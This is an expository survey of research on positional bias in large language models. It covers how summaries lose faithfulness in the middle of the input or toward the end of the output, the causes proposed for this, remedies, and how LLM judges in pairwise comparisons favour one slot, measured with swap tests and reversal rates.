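To choose a verifier, Wan and colleagues compared metrics on eight datasets of long documents and human-labelled summaries. They tried GPT-4o and MiniCheck, the trained verifier, with several ways of reading the documents. The table gives the average balanced accuracy, in percent, when each summary's score is the average of its sentence scores.

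| How the metric reads the documents | GPT-4o | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 64.1 | – |
| One at a time, keeping the highest score | 63.3 | 63.3 |
| One at a time, averaging the scores | 59.9 | 58.1 |
| One at a time, keeping the lowest score | 57.8 | 56.5 |
| In chunks of fixed size, keeping the highest score | – | 62.3 |

The best average, 64.1%, is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The scores behind it range from 52.2% on news collections (MultiNews) to 80.1% on medical papers (PubMed).

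A balanced accuracy of 63.3% means the detection rate exceeds the false alarm rate by only 26.6 percentage points. If the metric were equally accurate at every position, a true difference of 10 points in the share of unsupported content would appear as less than 3 points. Random errors therefore tend to hide a positional effect, but if the errors depend on position, the metric could show an effect that doesn't exist.

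GPT-4o's errors depended on the order of the documents when it read them all at once. Wan and colleagues ranked the documents by their similarity to the summary and put the most relevant one first, in the middle or last. On the five datasets with separate documents or sections, balanced accuracy differed by 2.4 to 7.8 points from its value in the original order. The largest change was on MultiNews, where the original order was random and should not have mattered. MultiNews has only 90 labelled summaries, so a few verdicts could account for much of the change.

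Checking the documents one at a time and keeping the highest score makes their order irrelevant, but lowers GPT-4o's performance by an average of 0.8 points. Wan and colleagues recommend this method and used it with MiniCheck for the rest of the study. It does not solve the separate order problem of a judge that chooses between two summaries.

### Faithfulness to the beginning, middle and end

The main analysis covered summaries from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, two Llama 3.1 models and two Mixtral models. Most inputs consisted of five documents, or five sections of one paper. On scientific papers from arXiv and PubMed and on MultiNews, the summaries were mostly more faithful to the beginning and end of the input than to the middle. On MultiXScience, which has the shortest inputs, they were most faithful to the beginning. On SummHay, which has 100 documents per input, GPT-4o and Claude Opus were less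 faithful to the middle, while Gemini 1.5 Pro was more faithful to the middle but had lower average faithfulness.

The curve alone cannot show that position causes the errors, because the middle of a scientific paper usually contains its methods and results, which may be harder to summarize than the introduction wherever they appear. To test whether position matters, Wan and colleagues ranked the documents by importance, measured as similarity to a reference summary. They put the most important document first, in the middle or last, and had GPT-4o summarize each version. The table gives the average faithfulness of the whole summary, in percent.

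| Dataset | Original order | Most important first | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 91.3 | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| PubMed | 91.3 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| MultiNews | 92.2 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| MultiXScience | 70.1 | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| SummHay | 73.5 | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

Wan and colleagues conclude that models are less faithful when the important documents are in the middle. That holds for MultiNews and MultiXScience, whose original order is random. But on the scientific papers, the middle position gave the highest scores, so the U-shaped curves for those papers may reflect content more than position. On SummHay, the end position scored highest, 21.9 points above the beginning. SummHay also had the largest change from the original order, 11.1 points.

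Input length may explain part of the variation. When Wan and colleagues added documents one at a time, faithfulness on the scientific papers first fell and then recovered. They suggest that beyond a certain length the models concentrate on the most recent documents. On MultiNews, faithfulness rose for most models as the input grew.

Wan and colleagues ran these tests in October 2024 on models of the GPT-4o generation. The effects may be much weaker in current models, as the short-answer tests suggest.

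Xu, Wu and Chang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs*, tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro along with seven open models. Each model received two or four short videos and wrote a separate summary of each. The researchers rotated the videos so that every one appeared in every slot, then measured how much of a human-written summary the model's version covered. For four videos with coverage C₁ to C₄, the middle-edge gap is

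(C₂ + C₃)/2 − (C₁ + C₄)/2,

and a negative value means that the middle does worse. Xu and colleagues also calculated a directional score, which is negative when earlier slots do better and positive when later ones do. This score can miss a weak middle. One open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, had average coverage of 0.439, 0.412, 0.405 and 0.429 across the four slots for household videos. The two ends nearly cancel out, so the directional score was close to zero, but the middle-edge gap was −2.6 points.

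For GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the middle-edge gap ranged from −2.0 to +1.5 points across the settings, with no consistent weakness in the middle. Pairs of videos produced larger effects. On short household videos, GPT-5.4 had a directional score of −15%, or coverage of about 0.46 for the first video and 0.34 for the second. Its summaries of the second video were often more generic. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored +18% in the same setting, favouring the second video. Each setting used only 27 groups of videos, so individual scores are uncertain, but a tester cannot assume that one model's pattern will apply to another. The study measured only coverage, so it does not show whether these models also make more errors about the videos they cover less.

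### Attention as a cause

Researchers have proposed two main causes of positional bias. One is the network's architecture, which favours early and late positions. The other is training, which can reward a model for favouring certain positions.

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, makes the case for architecture by studying networks that have had no training. Let x be a token's place in the input, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. In a simplified network of H layers without residual connections, its influence on the last token is

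(ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H−1)!.

In a one-layer network, the predicted influence of each input position on the output is 1 everywhere. With two layers, it is 2.3 a tenth of the way through the input, 0.7 halfway and 0.1 nine-tenths of the way through. Residual connections add a spike at the end, which makes the curve U-shaped. An untrained 24-layer network matched the predicted curve closely (rank correlation 0.99), and removing its positional encoding barely changed the result. After training, the same network kept the U shape and added spikes at the boundaries between documents. Chowdhury measured influence rather than accuracy, and does not consider the bias insurmountable.

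The positional preference also does not depend on the text's meaning. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) measured how much each position contributed to predicting the next word in four trained models. The profiles for ordinary text and for scrambled words were almost identical, with correlations above 0.99.

If uneven attention causes the errors, correcting it should remove them. *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* (2026) describes a 2024 method that moves a meaningless dummy passage through the input and records how much attention it receives at each position. Subtracting that baseline leaves the attention due to content. According to Chowdhury, this made models use information in the middle of the input significantly better.

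Attention sorting measures the attention each document receives, moves the most-attended documents to the end of the input and repeats. *Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether correcting the attention scores for position makes the repetition unnecessary. On one older model with a strong bias towards the end of the input, accuracy was 47.2% after one ordinary sort, 55.8% after one corrected sort and 70.7% after five ordinary sorts, so the correction closed 37% of the gap between one sort and five. It added nothing on a second model, where one ordinary sort already reached 94.8%. Tang and colleagues also chose their settings on the test data, so even the 37% may be too high.

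The effect can also occur without attention. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) found a U-shaped recall curve in Falcon Mamba 7B, which processes text in order and has no attention layers.

### Training in which position is informative

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, trained small models from scratch on lists of 64 words. Models that had to repeat the whole list in any order tended to start from the beginning, while those that had to repeat only the last few words recalled later words better. GPT-2 models that learned both tasks produced the U-shaped curve. A larger Llama model recalled nearly every word but began its recall from both ends.

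The same study found that a model's architecture also affects whether it favours the beginning of a list. T5, whose encoder lets every word draw on the words before and after it, learned the whole-list task without this preference, while a recurrent network, which reads only forwards, developed it. Salvatore and colleagues also disrupted "attention sinks" in the GPT-2 and Llama models. These are the first few tokens, which receive more attention than their meaning warrants. The disruption removed the preference for the beginning and worsened recall of the full list, but it did not worsen recall of the last few words.

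Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Make Position Uninformative*, explain how training data can teach a preference for certain positions. Suppose a model must work out which of several documents contains the answer. The best estimate of the probability that it is document xⱼ, in position j, is proportional to

π(j) × F₁(xⱼ) / F₀ⱼ(xⱼ).

Here π(j) is how often the answer appears in position j in the training data, F₁ is the probability of seeing such a document if it contains the answer, and F₀ⱼ is the probability of seeing it in position j if it does not. Search engines put the most convincing wrong documents near the top. Suppose 60% of answer documents look convincing, compared with 30% of wrong documents near the top and 10% near the bottom. For a convincing document, the ratio F₁/F₀ⱼ is then 2 near the top and 6 near the bottom, so a model trained on such data does best by trusting convincing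 documents less when they are near the top. If the answer is equally likely to appear anywhere and the wrong documents are in random order, position carries no information, so the best strategy is to ignore it.

Ma and colleagues tested this by training Vicuna-7B, an older open model, on the same questions with the documents arranged differently. Training with the documents in search order shifted accuracy towards the end of the input, and reversing that order shifted it back. Placing the answer only in late positions produced the strongest shift. Search order had the same effect when they trained the model on human-written reference answers. All four results matched the prediction, which is strong evidence that fine-tuning can create or remove a positional preference, but they do not show how much of the original U-shaped pattern came from the data used to build the model.

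The proposed remedy, Exchangeable Self-Distillation, first collects the model's answer to each question when the input includes only the document containing the answer. It then trains the model to give the same answer when that document is in a random position among 19 shuffled distractors. Training Vicuna-7B took 2,287 examples and 51 minutes on one GPU. The evaluation measured accuracy on 735 test questions.

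| Position of the answer document | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.0 | 49.1 | 46.7 | 48.2 | 58.0 | 52.0 |
| After training | 55.1 | 57.0 | 61.1 | 64.5 | 65.7 | 60.7 |

The average score and the score at the worst position both improved by more than eight points. But the gap between the best and worst positions only narrowed from 11.3 to 10.6 points, because scores now rose with position instead of following a U shape. Ma and colleagues traced this slope to the model's positional encoding, and adjusting the encoding flattened it. Training data and architecture therefore both contribute to positional bias. Across six models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the average and worst-position scores improved in all 12 comparisons, and the spread between positions fell significantly in nine.

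The study also bears on the attention explanation. A rival method that trained the model directly to attend to the answer document increased that attention three times as much as self-distillation did. Yet the model's worst-position accuracy on the development questions was 46.7% with this method, compared with 51.3% before any of this training.

### Which remedies hold up

For anyone able to train the model, shuffling the training documents is the best-supported way to reduce positional bias. *Never Lost in the Middle* (2023) trained a model on questions whose answer could appear anywhere in the input, and that model handled shuffled documents better than the others did. When Ma and colleagues compared methods on Vicuna-7B, ordinary fine-tuning on shuffled documents did about as well as self-distillation, so the shuffling is probably what reduces the effect of position. Self-distillation,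 however, needs no reference answers and changes other behaviour less. Fine-tuning on short reference answers made Vicuna-7B worse at every summarization task in a separate benchmark. Self-distillation had almost the same average on the test questions as CORD, an earlier method that also reorders documents in training, but its score at the worst position was 7.6 points higher.

Someone who uses a model through a commercial interface cannot retrain it. The best-supported options are choosing a larger model and turning on extended reasoning. However, reasoning adds cost and delay, and Li and colleagues tested it only on questions with short answers.

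Wan and colleagues used GPT-4o to test remedies for positional bias in summaries. Telling the model to focus on the top or bottom documents made its summaries more faithful to them. Telling it to focus on the middle documents helped on two datasets, but on PubMed, telling it to focus on the top improved faithfulness to the middle more. Three more elaborate methods produced less faithful summaries than the plain prompt on every dataset. One summarized each document separately and then merged the summaries. Another updated a running summary after each document, and often kept only material from the first or last. The third generated a summary for every order of the documents and asked the model to combine them. These methods may have done worse because each extra round of rewriting can introduce errors. A newer model might merge summaries more accurately, so the methods are worth retesting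 before ruling them out.

### When order carries meaning

Order is often part of a text's content, but all these tests treat any effect of position as a fault. If a council page says "The council expects repairs to take six weeks" and, further down, "The council now expects repairs to take nine weeks," swapping the sentences makes it unclear which estimate is current, and a good summary might change. Reordering a story can change what each character knew at a given time, and the first paragraph of a news report normally contains what the journalist considered most important. A model that ignored order would summarize all of these texts badly.

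Positional bias is harder to identify in search results, because their order is evidence of relevance. *ResRank* (2026) describes a system that re-sorts passages from a search engine, and reversing their original order lowered its average score by more than six points. The system may be making reasonable use of the search ranking, or it may also favour early passages whatever their rank, and the experiment cannot separate the two. Ma and colleagues found some evidence that training on shuffled documents does not sacrifice useful information. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B gained 4.0 to 5.5 points on documents in real search order, and its score did not fall on questions whose answer was already at the top.

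The order of posts in an online discussion helps show who is replying to whom, so shuffling them would damage the text. But an early post is not necessarily important. Olabisi, Mitra and Agrawal (2026) point out in *ThreadSumm* that key content can appear anywhere in a chain of replies, and that a summarizer that favours early posts over-represents whichever viewpoint came first.

Distinguishing coverage from faithfulness answers part of the objection. The order of a news report can justify a summary that gives more space to the opening, but making more unsupported statements about the middle is a failure of faithfulness in any kind of text, provided the middle is no harder to summarize.

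Before testing coverage, the tester has to decide which rearrangements preserve the meaning. Wan and colleagues' results on MultiNews are easier to interpret than those on scientific papers because rearranging a paper's sections breaks its argument. When the order of the whole text matters, the tester can keep it and insert one independent item at different points. For example, a notice that the town library closes at noon on Friday could go near the start, middle or end of a long council report. A summary might reasonably mention the notice in one version and omit it in another, but the question "When does the library close on Friday?" has the same answer in all three.

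## Testing whether errors gather in one part of the output

A model can make more mistakes in one part of its output even if it uses every part of its input equally well. Testers check for this by dividing each output into equal parts, scoring the claims in each part and comparing the average scores.

### Errors at the end of summaries

Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, ran this test on summaries from Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini. All four models summarized Wikipedia articles of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. Llama also summarized government reports and scientific papers from arXiv and PubMed. The models wrote short summaries of 100 to 200 words and long summaries whose target length rose with the input, from 200–250 words to 1,600–2,000 words.

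Llama 3.1 8B split each summary sentence into atomic claims, and an entailment model gave each claim its best score against any piece of the source. The researchers then divided each summary into five bins of equal length and averaged the claim scores in each bin. If b₁ to b₅ are the averages, their sensitivity score is

sensitivity = 100 × [(b₁ + b₂ + b₃ + b₄)/4 − b₅].

A positive value means the last fifth is less faithful than the rest. The paper's text describes the subtraction in reverse order, but its tables use this formula.

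In the paper's main results for Llama 3.1 8B, long summaries of 3,000-token articles score 0.75, 0.70, 0.69, 0.65 and 0.58, from the first fifth of the summary to the last. The first four fifths average 0.6975, so the sensitivity is 100 × (0.6975 − 0.58), or about 11.8 points. But an appendix lists these scores under GPT-4o mini and lists Llama's as 0.71, 0.72, 0.72, 0.74 and 0.62, for a sensitivity of 10.25. The last fifth scores lowest in both sets, but the main table is probably mislabelled, since all eight of its rows match GPT-4o mini's in the appendix.

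The next table uses the appendix's numbers for Wikipedia, averaged over the eight input lengths.

| Model | Sensitivity, short summaries | Sensitivity, long summaries | Last fifth, short summaries | Last fifth, long summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 8.3 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.3 | 7.2 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.7 | 8.4 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.8 | 0.7 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

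Mistral is the exception, but only for long summaries. The last fifth of its long summaries scored lowest at only two of the eight input lengths, compared with seven of eight for its short summaries.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the problem gets worse in long summaries. Both measures support this for Llama and Qwen. For GPT-4o mini, the last fifth became less faithful, but the sensitivity fell because the earlier fifths declined slightly more. Individual results also vary a good deal. Qwen's sensitivity for long summaries was 11.0 at 6,000 tokens and 1.5 at 7,000, and the tables give no margins of error.

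On the other three collections, Llama's long summaries had a positive sensitivity at every input length, but in five of those 24 cases the opening fifth scored lower than the closing one. For arXiv papers of 6,000 tokens, the fifths scored 0.69, 0.82, 0.79, 0.75 and 0.75, from first to last. The sensitivity of 1.25 suggests a slightly weak ending, but the opening scored lowest.

### Why the last part might be worse

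Summaries usually put the main points first, so any summary might be less faithful at the end. Yang and colleagues checked this with human-written summaries of news articles about 2,000 tokens long. These summaries became less faithful around the middle and recovered at the end, while the faithfulness of Llama's summaries of such articles fell below 0.6 in the final part. A less faithful ending is therefore not inevitable, although the human and Llama summaries may have ended with claims that differed in difficulty.

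Another possible cause is that a model attends more to its own text and less to the source as the output grows. The researchers divided the input and the summary into blocks of 100 tokens and measured the attention between these blocks and the summary's first, middle and last sentences. In Llama, the average attention weight for the last sentence was nearly four times that for the other two. In Mistral, whose long summaries mostly stayed faithful to the source at the end, all three sentences had similar weights.

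This evidence is correlational. Llama and Mistral differ in many ways besides attention, and the researchers did not change the attention to see whether the errors moved. The attention and the errors could also have a common cause, since a model that has used up the clear points in a source might elaborate on its own text, which would raise both its attention to that text and its error rate. Ma and colleagues' experiment with input documents is another reason for caution, because training a model to attend to the right document did not make its answers more accurate.

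Experimental evidence from text written without a source suggests that models run out of reliable material. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths. About 94.5% of the claims were true in 100-word biographies and 90.5% in 500-word ones. To isolate the effect of preceding text, they asked for a section of varying length on the person's early life, followed by 200 words on their career. The career section was about 92.5% accurate when the early-life section was 100 words long and 92.3% when it was 400. Keeping to one topic had a larger effect. Biographies that spent 400 words on a single topic were 2.3 to 2.9 points less accurate than those that divided the 400 words between two.

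Models that describe images also usually make their errors late in a description. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) made the errors appear earlier by cropping the image to about a third of its area, or by including two sentences of description in the prompt and asking for further details. Both changes left the model with less to describe, so length alone cannot explain the late errors.

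Early errors could also cause later ones, but the evidence is mixed. When Zhao and colleagues put a false birth date in the first sentence of a biography, the rest was as accurate as before. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) likewise found that an unfaithful sentence barely predicted whether the next one would be.

Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, found that earlier errors strongly affected later accuracy in a more mechanical task, replacing each letter of a DNA sequence with its complement (A becomes T, C becomes G). Inserting errors into the model's earlier output made its later letters less accurate. Correcting earlier errors raised accuracy, but by less than inserting errors lowered it. Longer output also lowered accuracy, but 95% of that decline came within the first 67 letters. The results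 of the two tasks may differ because a faulty sequence gives the model a bad pattern to continue, whereas a wrong birth date has little bearing on someone's career.

### Remedies and the flaw in the sensitivity score

Yang and colleagues tried four remedies on long summaries of 7,000-token Wikipedia articles. BooookScore splits the input into chunks of 2,048 tokens, summarizes each one and merges the results. MInference processes long inputs efficiently by computing only part of the attention. LongWriter is a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to write long texts. AdaCAD changes how the model picks each token, giving the source more influence.

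| Method | Bin 1 | Bin 2 | Bin 3 | Bin 4 | Bin 5 | Average | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 10.3 |
| BooookScore | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 2.0 |
| MInference | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 7.0 |
| LongWriter | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 6.5 |
| AdaCAD | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 15.8 |

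AdaCAD improved every bin except the last, which scored 0.64 with or without it, so its sensitivity was much worse. Yet a reader would find fewer unsupported claims in the AdaCAD summary overall, and no more at the end. AdaCAD and BooookScore have the same average, although their sensitivities differ by nearly 14 points.

The sensitivity score can also make a bad method look good. A summarizer that scored 0.64 in all five bins would have a sensitivity of zero, though it would be worse than Llama alone. LongWriter scores lowest in the fourth bin, which lowers the average of the first four bins and therefore the sensitivity. Reports of sensitivity therefore need to include all five bin scores.

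Summarizing in chunks is the most promising of these methods, since it raised the last bin by 0.11 and barely lowered the first. Smaller differences are weaker evidence, because Llama's results for the same input length are up to 0.04 higher per bin in the paper's appendix. Wan and colleagues, however, found that merging separate summaries made GPT-4o less faithful, so the benefit of chunking may depend on the model and the length of the summary. Yang and colleagues point out that chunking avoids writing a long text directly from a long input.

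Stopping early is a simpler option, though it loses content. *Know When To Stop* (2024) found that several versions of Llama 2 tended to state correct facts first and incorrect ones later, which suggests ending the text before the errors begin. In *From Single to Multi* (2024), Belem, Maekawa and colleagues cut bullet-point summaries to their first five points. This raised F1, a score that combines accuracy and coverage, by only 0.4 to 2.5 points.

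### Other tasks and newer models

Human annotators also find errors gathering late in the output, so the pattern is not just a product of automatic scoring. For *RAGTruth* (2024), Niu, Wu and colleagues had people mark the hallucinated words in nearly 18,000 responses from six models, including GPT-4. The marked words clustered towards the end in news summaries and in answers to questions. In descriptions of businesses written from structured data, relatively more marked words fell in the first half, where models often made mistakes about the business's attributes. *Understanding Retrieval Augmentation for Long-Form Question Answering* (2023) also used human labels and found that the last sentence of an answer was almost twice as likely as the others to lack support.

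Belem and colleagues tested larger models, including Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o, on summaries of several documents. Later bullet points were generally less accurate, but accuracy rose over the first three points because the models often opened with broad remarks. Part of the late decline depends on what counts as an error. The study compared each point with a fixed list of expected points, so a closing "takeaway" could count as a hallucination even if the documents supported it. When the researchers read the errors in the news summaries, they found that fabrication accounted for less than 9% of each model's total.

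Amit and colleagues tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on tasks with one exact answer, such as multiplying matrices. Accuracy was higher early in the output than late. The scoring probably exaggerates the difference, because it compares items strictly by their place in the sequence. If a model skips one letter of a DNA sequence, most of the letters after it can count as wrong.

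Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern in stories. In *Lost in Stories*, they asked models to write stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and looked for passages that contradicted each other. The contradictions tended to appear around the middle. The number of contradictions rose roughly in proportion to length, so the rate per word was not clearly higher in longer stories. In stories of about 9,000 words, GPT-5 averaged 0.09 contradictions per story and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.37.

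Neither of these studies of newer models measured faithfulness to a source. The evidence for unfaithful endings comes from models of GPT-4o's generation or earlier, so a team that uses a current model would need to run its own test.

### Controls for a careful test

Testers should first check output length, because models often miss the requested length. For 7,000-token articles, Yang and colleagues requested 1,400 to 1,750 words, but the four models averaged between 751 and 925. LongWriter averaged 3,291, so one of its bins held nearly as much text as a whole summary from the others. The researchers also excluded outputs with repeated sentences or paragraphs, which may have removed some of the worst endings. Testers should group outputs by actual length and report how many they excluded.

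Length also affects what the last bin contains. In a 170-word summary, the last fifth is about 34 words, often a single closing sentence. To test whether errors come from writing a conclusion or from distance from the start, the tester can request summaries of 200 and 800 words and compare words 160 to 200 in each. If errors are common there only in the shorter summaries, the conclusion is the more likely cause.

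To control for claim difficulty, the tester can change the order of the topics. Half the briefings on the Harrow Street bridge could begin with the repair costs and end with the bus diversions, and the other half could do the reverse. If the section on costs is less faithful when it comes last, its subject cannot explain the difference. The order of the source should stay the same so that changes in the input don't affect the result. This control covers the body of a briefing but not its conclusion, which has to come at the end.

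Conclusions are also hard for verifiers to check, because they often combine facts from distant parts of the source. A metric like Yang and colleagues', which keeps only the best score from a single passage, can score such claims too low. Rechecking low-scoring claims against the full document would remove some of these false alarms.

LLM judges that read the whole output can introduce positional bias. In *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), GPT-4o detected errors at the beginning and end of a response more reliably than errors in the middle, and a trained classifier did best towards the end. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), models tested on financial documents detected errors best in the closing section and worst in the middle. A judge that detects errors best at the end could make evenly spread errors seem to gather there. This bias probably does not explain the contradictions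 in the middle of stories, since a judge that is weakest in the middle would tend to miss them.

Human labels for each bin can reveal these problems. Suppose 10% of claims are unsupported in every bin of a set of summaries, and a metric detects 80% of them wherever they are. Its false alarm rate is 10% in the first four bins but 25% in the last, where more claims combine distant facts. The metric then flags 17% of the claims in the earlier bins (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) and 30.5% in the last (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.25), a difference that comes entirely from its false alarms.

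People can detect this by labeling a random sample of claims from each bin, including claims the metric did not flag, without knowing where each claim appeared. Yang and colleagues did not check their scores by bin in this way, so some of the decline they measured could come from false alarms.

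## Testing whether a model used as a judge favours a position

Many evaluations use pairwise judging, in which an LLM judge compares two texts instead of grading each one. For example, the judge may read a source and two summaries and name the better summary. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, trace the practice to two 2023 projects: MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with human verdicts on the answers, and Chatbot Arena, a crowdsourced leaderboard.

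The order of the two summaries can bias the verdict. The order of the source documents can also bias it, as Wan and colleagues found for faithfulness scores, but the tests below swap only the summaries.

### The swap test

The swap test shows a judge the same two texts twice, in reverse order the second time. Suppose one summary of the bridge page gives the repair estimate and the other covers the buses. If the judge picks the summary with the estimate both times, its choice didn't change with the order. If it answers "the first one" both times, it has favoured a position and picked a different summary each time, so at least one of its verdicts is wrong.

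If the judge may also declare a tie, each pair of verdicts has one of four outcomes. These are invented results for 100 pairs.

| Outcome | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The same text wins in both orders | 60 |
| Tie in both orders | 10 |
| Tie in one order, a winner in the other | 10 |
| The same slot wins in both orders | 20 |

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) defines several rates from these counts. The reversal rate covers only pairs in which the same slot won twice, so here it is 20%. Total order disagreement adds the pairs with a tie in only one order, which makes 30%. Winner coverage, the share of pairs with a consistent winner, is 60%. Among the 80 pairs that had a winner in both orders, 20 reversed, or 25%. This judge's inconsistency could therefore be correctly reported as 20%, 25% or 30%, depending on the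 rate used.

Another common measure is the first slot's share of the wins. The 100 pairs produce 200 verdicts, of which 30 are ties. The 60 consistent winners each win once from each slot, giving each slot 60 wins. Suppose the ten pairs with a single tie add five wins to each slot, and the 20 reversed pairs, split evenly between the slots, add 20 wins to each. The first slot then has 85 of the 170 wins, or half. The judge has no overall preference for either slot, yet it reversed its verdict on a fifth of the pairs. If all 20 reversals had favoured the first slot, its share would be 105 out of 170, or 62%. The share shows only whether reversals favour one slot overall, so it cannot replace the reversal rate.

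Reversals also set a minimum error rate. If one text in each pair is better, one of the judge's two verdicts on a reversed pair must be wrong. A judge shown each pair once, in a random order, would therefore get about ten of the 20 reversed pairs wrong, plus any pairs on which it consistently picks the worse text. Swapping the order cannot detect these consistent errors. For example, a judge that always chose the longer summary would give the same verdict in both orders.

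### How often verdicts reverse

Zarei and colleagues had four models summarize 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. In the first drafts, the longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons, so the researchers had the models rewrite each summary to about 10% of its article's length. Four judges then compared every pair of summaries in both orders, 1,200 pairs per judge, and had to name a winner each time. The researchers ran the test once with the article before the summaries and once with it after them. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the judge chose the summary in the same position both times.

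| Judge | Article first: first slot | Article first: second slot | Article last: first slot | Article last: second slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3 | 1.0 | 7.2 | 25.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7 | 17.3 | 10.2 | 35.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4 | 11.7 | 8.4 | 40.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19.3 | 5.9 | 11.3 | 12.3 |

Adding the two columns for a layout gives the reversal rate, which runs from 24% to 53%. The direction of the bias depends on the layout. In seven of the eight settings, the judge favoured the slot next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, strongly favoured the first slot when the article came first and the second slot when the article came last. It is therefore misleading to say that a judge "prefers the first answer" without describing the prompt. Neither layout was best for every judge.

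Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges choose by position when they cannot tell which summary is better. Their similarity measurements give this little support, because the reversed pairs were barely more alike than the consistent ones (0.876 against 0.868, where 1 means the same meaning). But nearly all the pairs were similar in meaning, so the comparison was a weak test of this idea.

Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on MT-Bench in March and April 2026. They measured how far the first slot's share of wins was from one half, in either direction. The results ran from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. Much like the invented judge whose reversals cancelled out, Kimi K2.5 scored only 0.004 but changed its verdict on 9.5% of pairs when the answers were swapped. Claude Opus 4.6 also scored 0.004 and changed its verdict on 3.8% of pairs.

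Some of the published values are too high to reflect slot preference alone. When every verdict names a winner, the first slot's share can differ from one half by at most half the reversal rate. Qwen 3 8B's value of 0.192 exceeds even its full rate of changed verdicts, 18.9%. Ties may explain this, since frequent ties push the first slot's share of all verdicts below one half even if the judge has no preference. The rate of changed verdicts is therefore safer to compare.

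That rate rises on harder material. The median was 17% on JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct, compared with 9% on MT-Bench.

The answers in MT-Bench average about 190 tokens. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces LongJudgeBench, whose outputs average about 9,200 tokens and include research reports, scientific surveys and stories, all with expert judgments. The best of 32 combinations of judge and prompt agreed with the experts 67% of the time on average, and the mean across all 32 was 56%. The paper runs the swap test on the two collections that use pairwise judging, creative writing (about 3,500 tokens per text on average) and medical reviews (about 4,800). The table gives percentages for the plain prompt.

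| Judge | Reversed, creative writing | Agreed with experts, creative writing | Reversed, medical reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.7 | 51.1 | 48.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.0 | 58.4 | 45.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.0 | 52.7 | 55.6 |
| Qwen3-Max | 43.0 | 58.8 | 38.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 21.3 | 63.9 | 37.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 17.9 | 59.1 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | 16.0 | 61.6 | 21.1 |
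| Kimi-K2.6 | 10.6 | 55.9 | 23.3 |

Length may not be the cause of these high rates, because the tasks also differ from those in MT-Bench. Taste in fiction is subjective, and the medical comparisons require specialist knowledge. Qwen3-32B reversed its choice more often with extended reasoning on both collections.

Kimi-K2.6 was the most stable judge of creative writing but agreed with the experts less often than most of the others. The agreement figures average both orders, so a pair counts as half right if the judge reversed its verdict when the order changed. If every verdict named a winner, the agreement and reversal rates together show how often each judge was right on the pairs it decided consistently. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reversed its verdict on 62% of pairs, which contribute 31 of its 58.4 points. The other 38% contribute the remaining 27.4 points, so it agreed with the experts on about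 72% of them. The same calculation gives Kimi-K2.6 about 57%, so DeepSeek-V4-Flash was more trustworthy when its two verdicts agreed, though they agreed on far fewer pairs.

### Repeatability and validity

Developers often check a judge by running it several times on the same comparisons. Norman and colleagues measured this test-retest agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. On MT-Bench, Qwen 3 8B had the highest agreement of any judge, 0.992. It also had the largest position bias, and on JudgeBench, swapping the two answers changed its verdict 36.7% of the time.

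These results are compatible because a repeat run keeps the texts in the same order. A judge that always chose the first text would give the same verdicts in every repeat run, but would reverse its verdict on every pair in a swap test. Repeatability therefore measures whether a judge is stable, but not whether it responds to quality.

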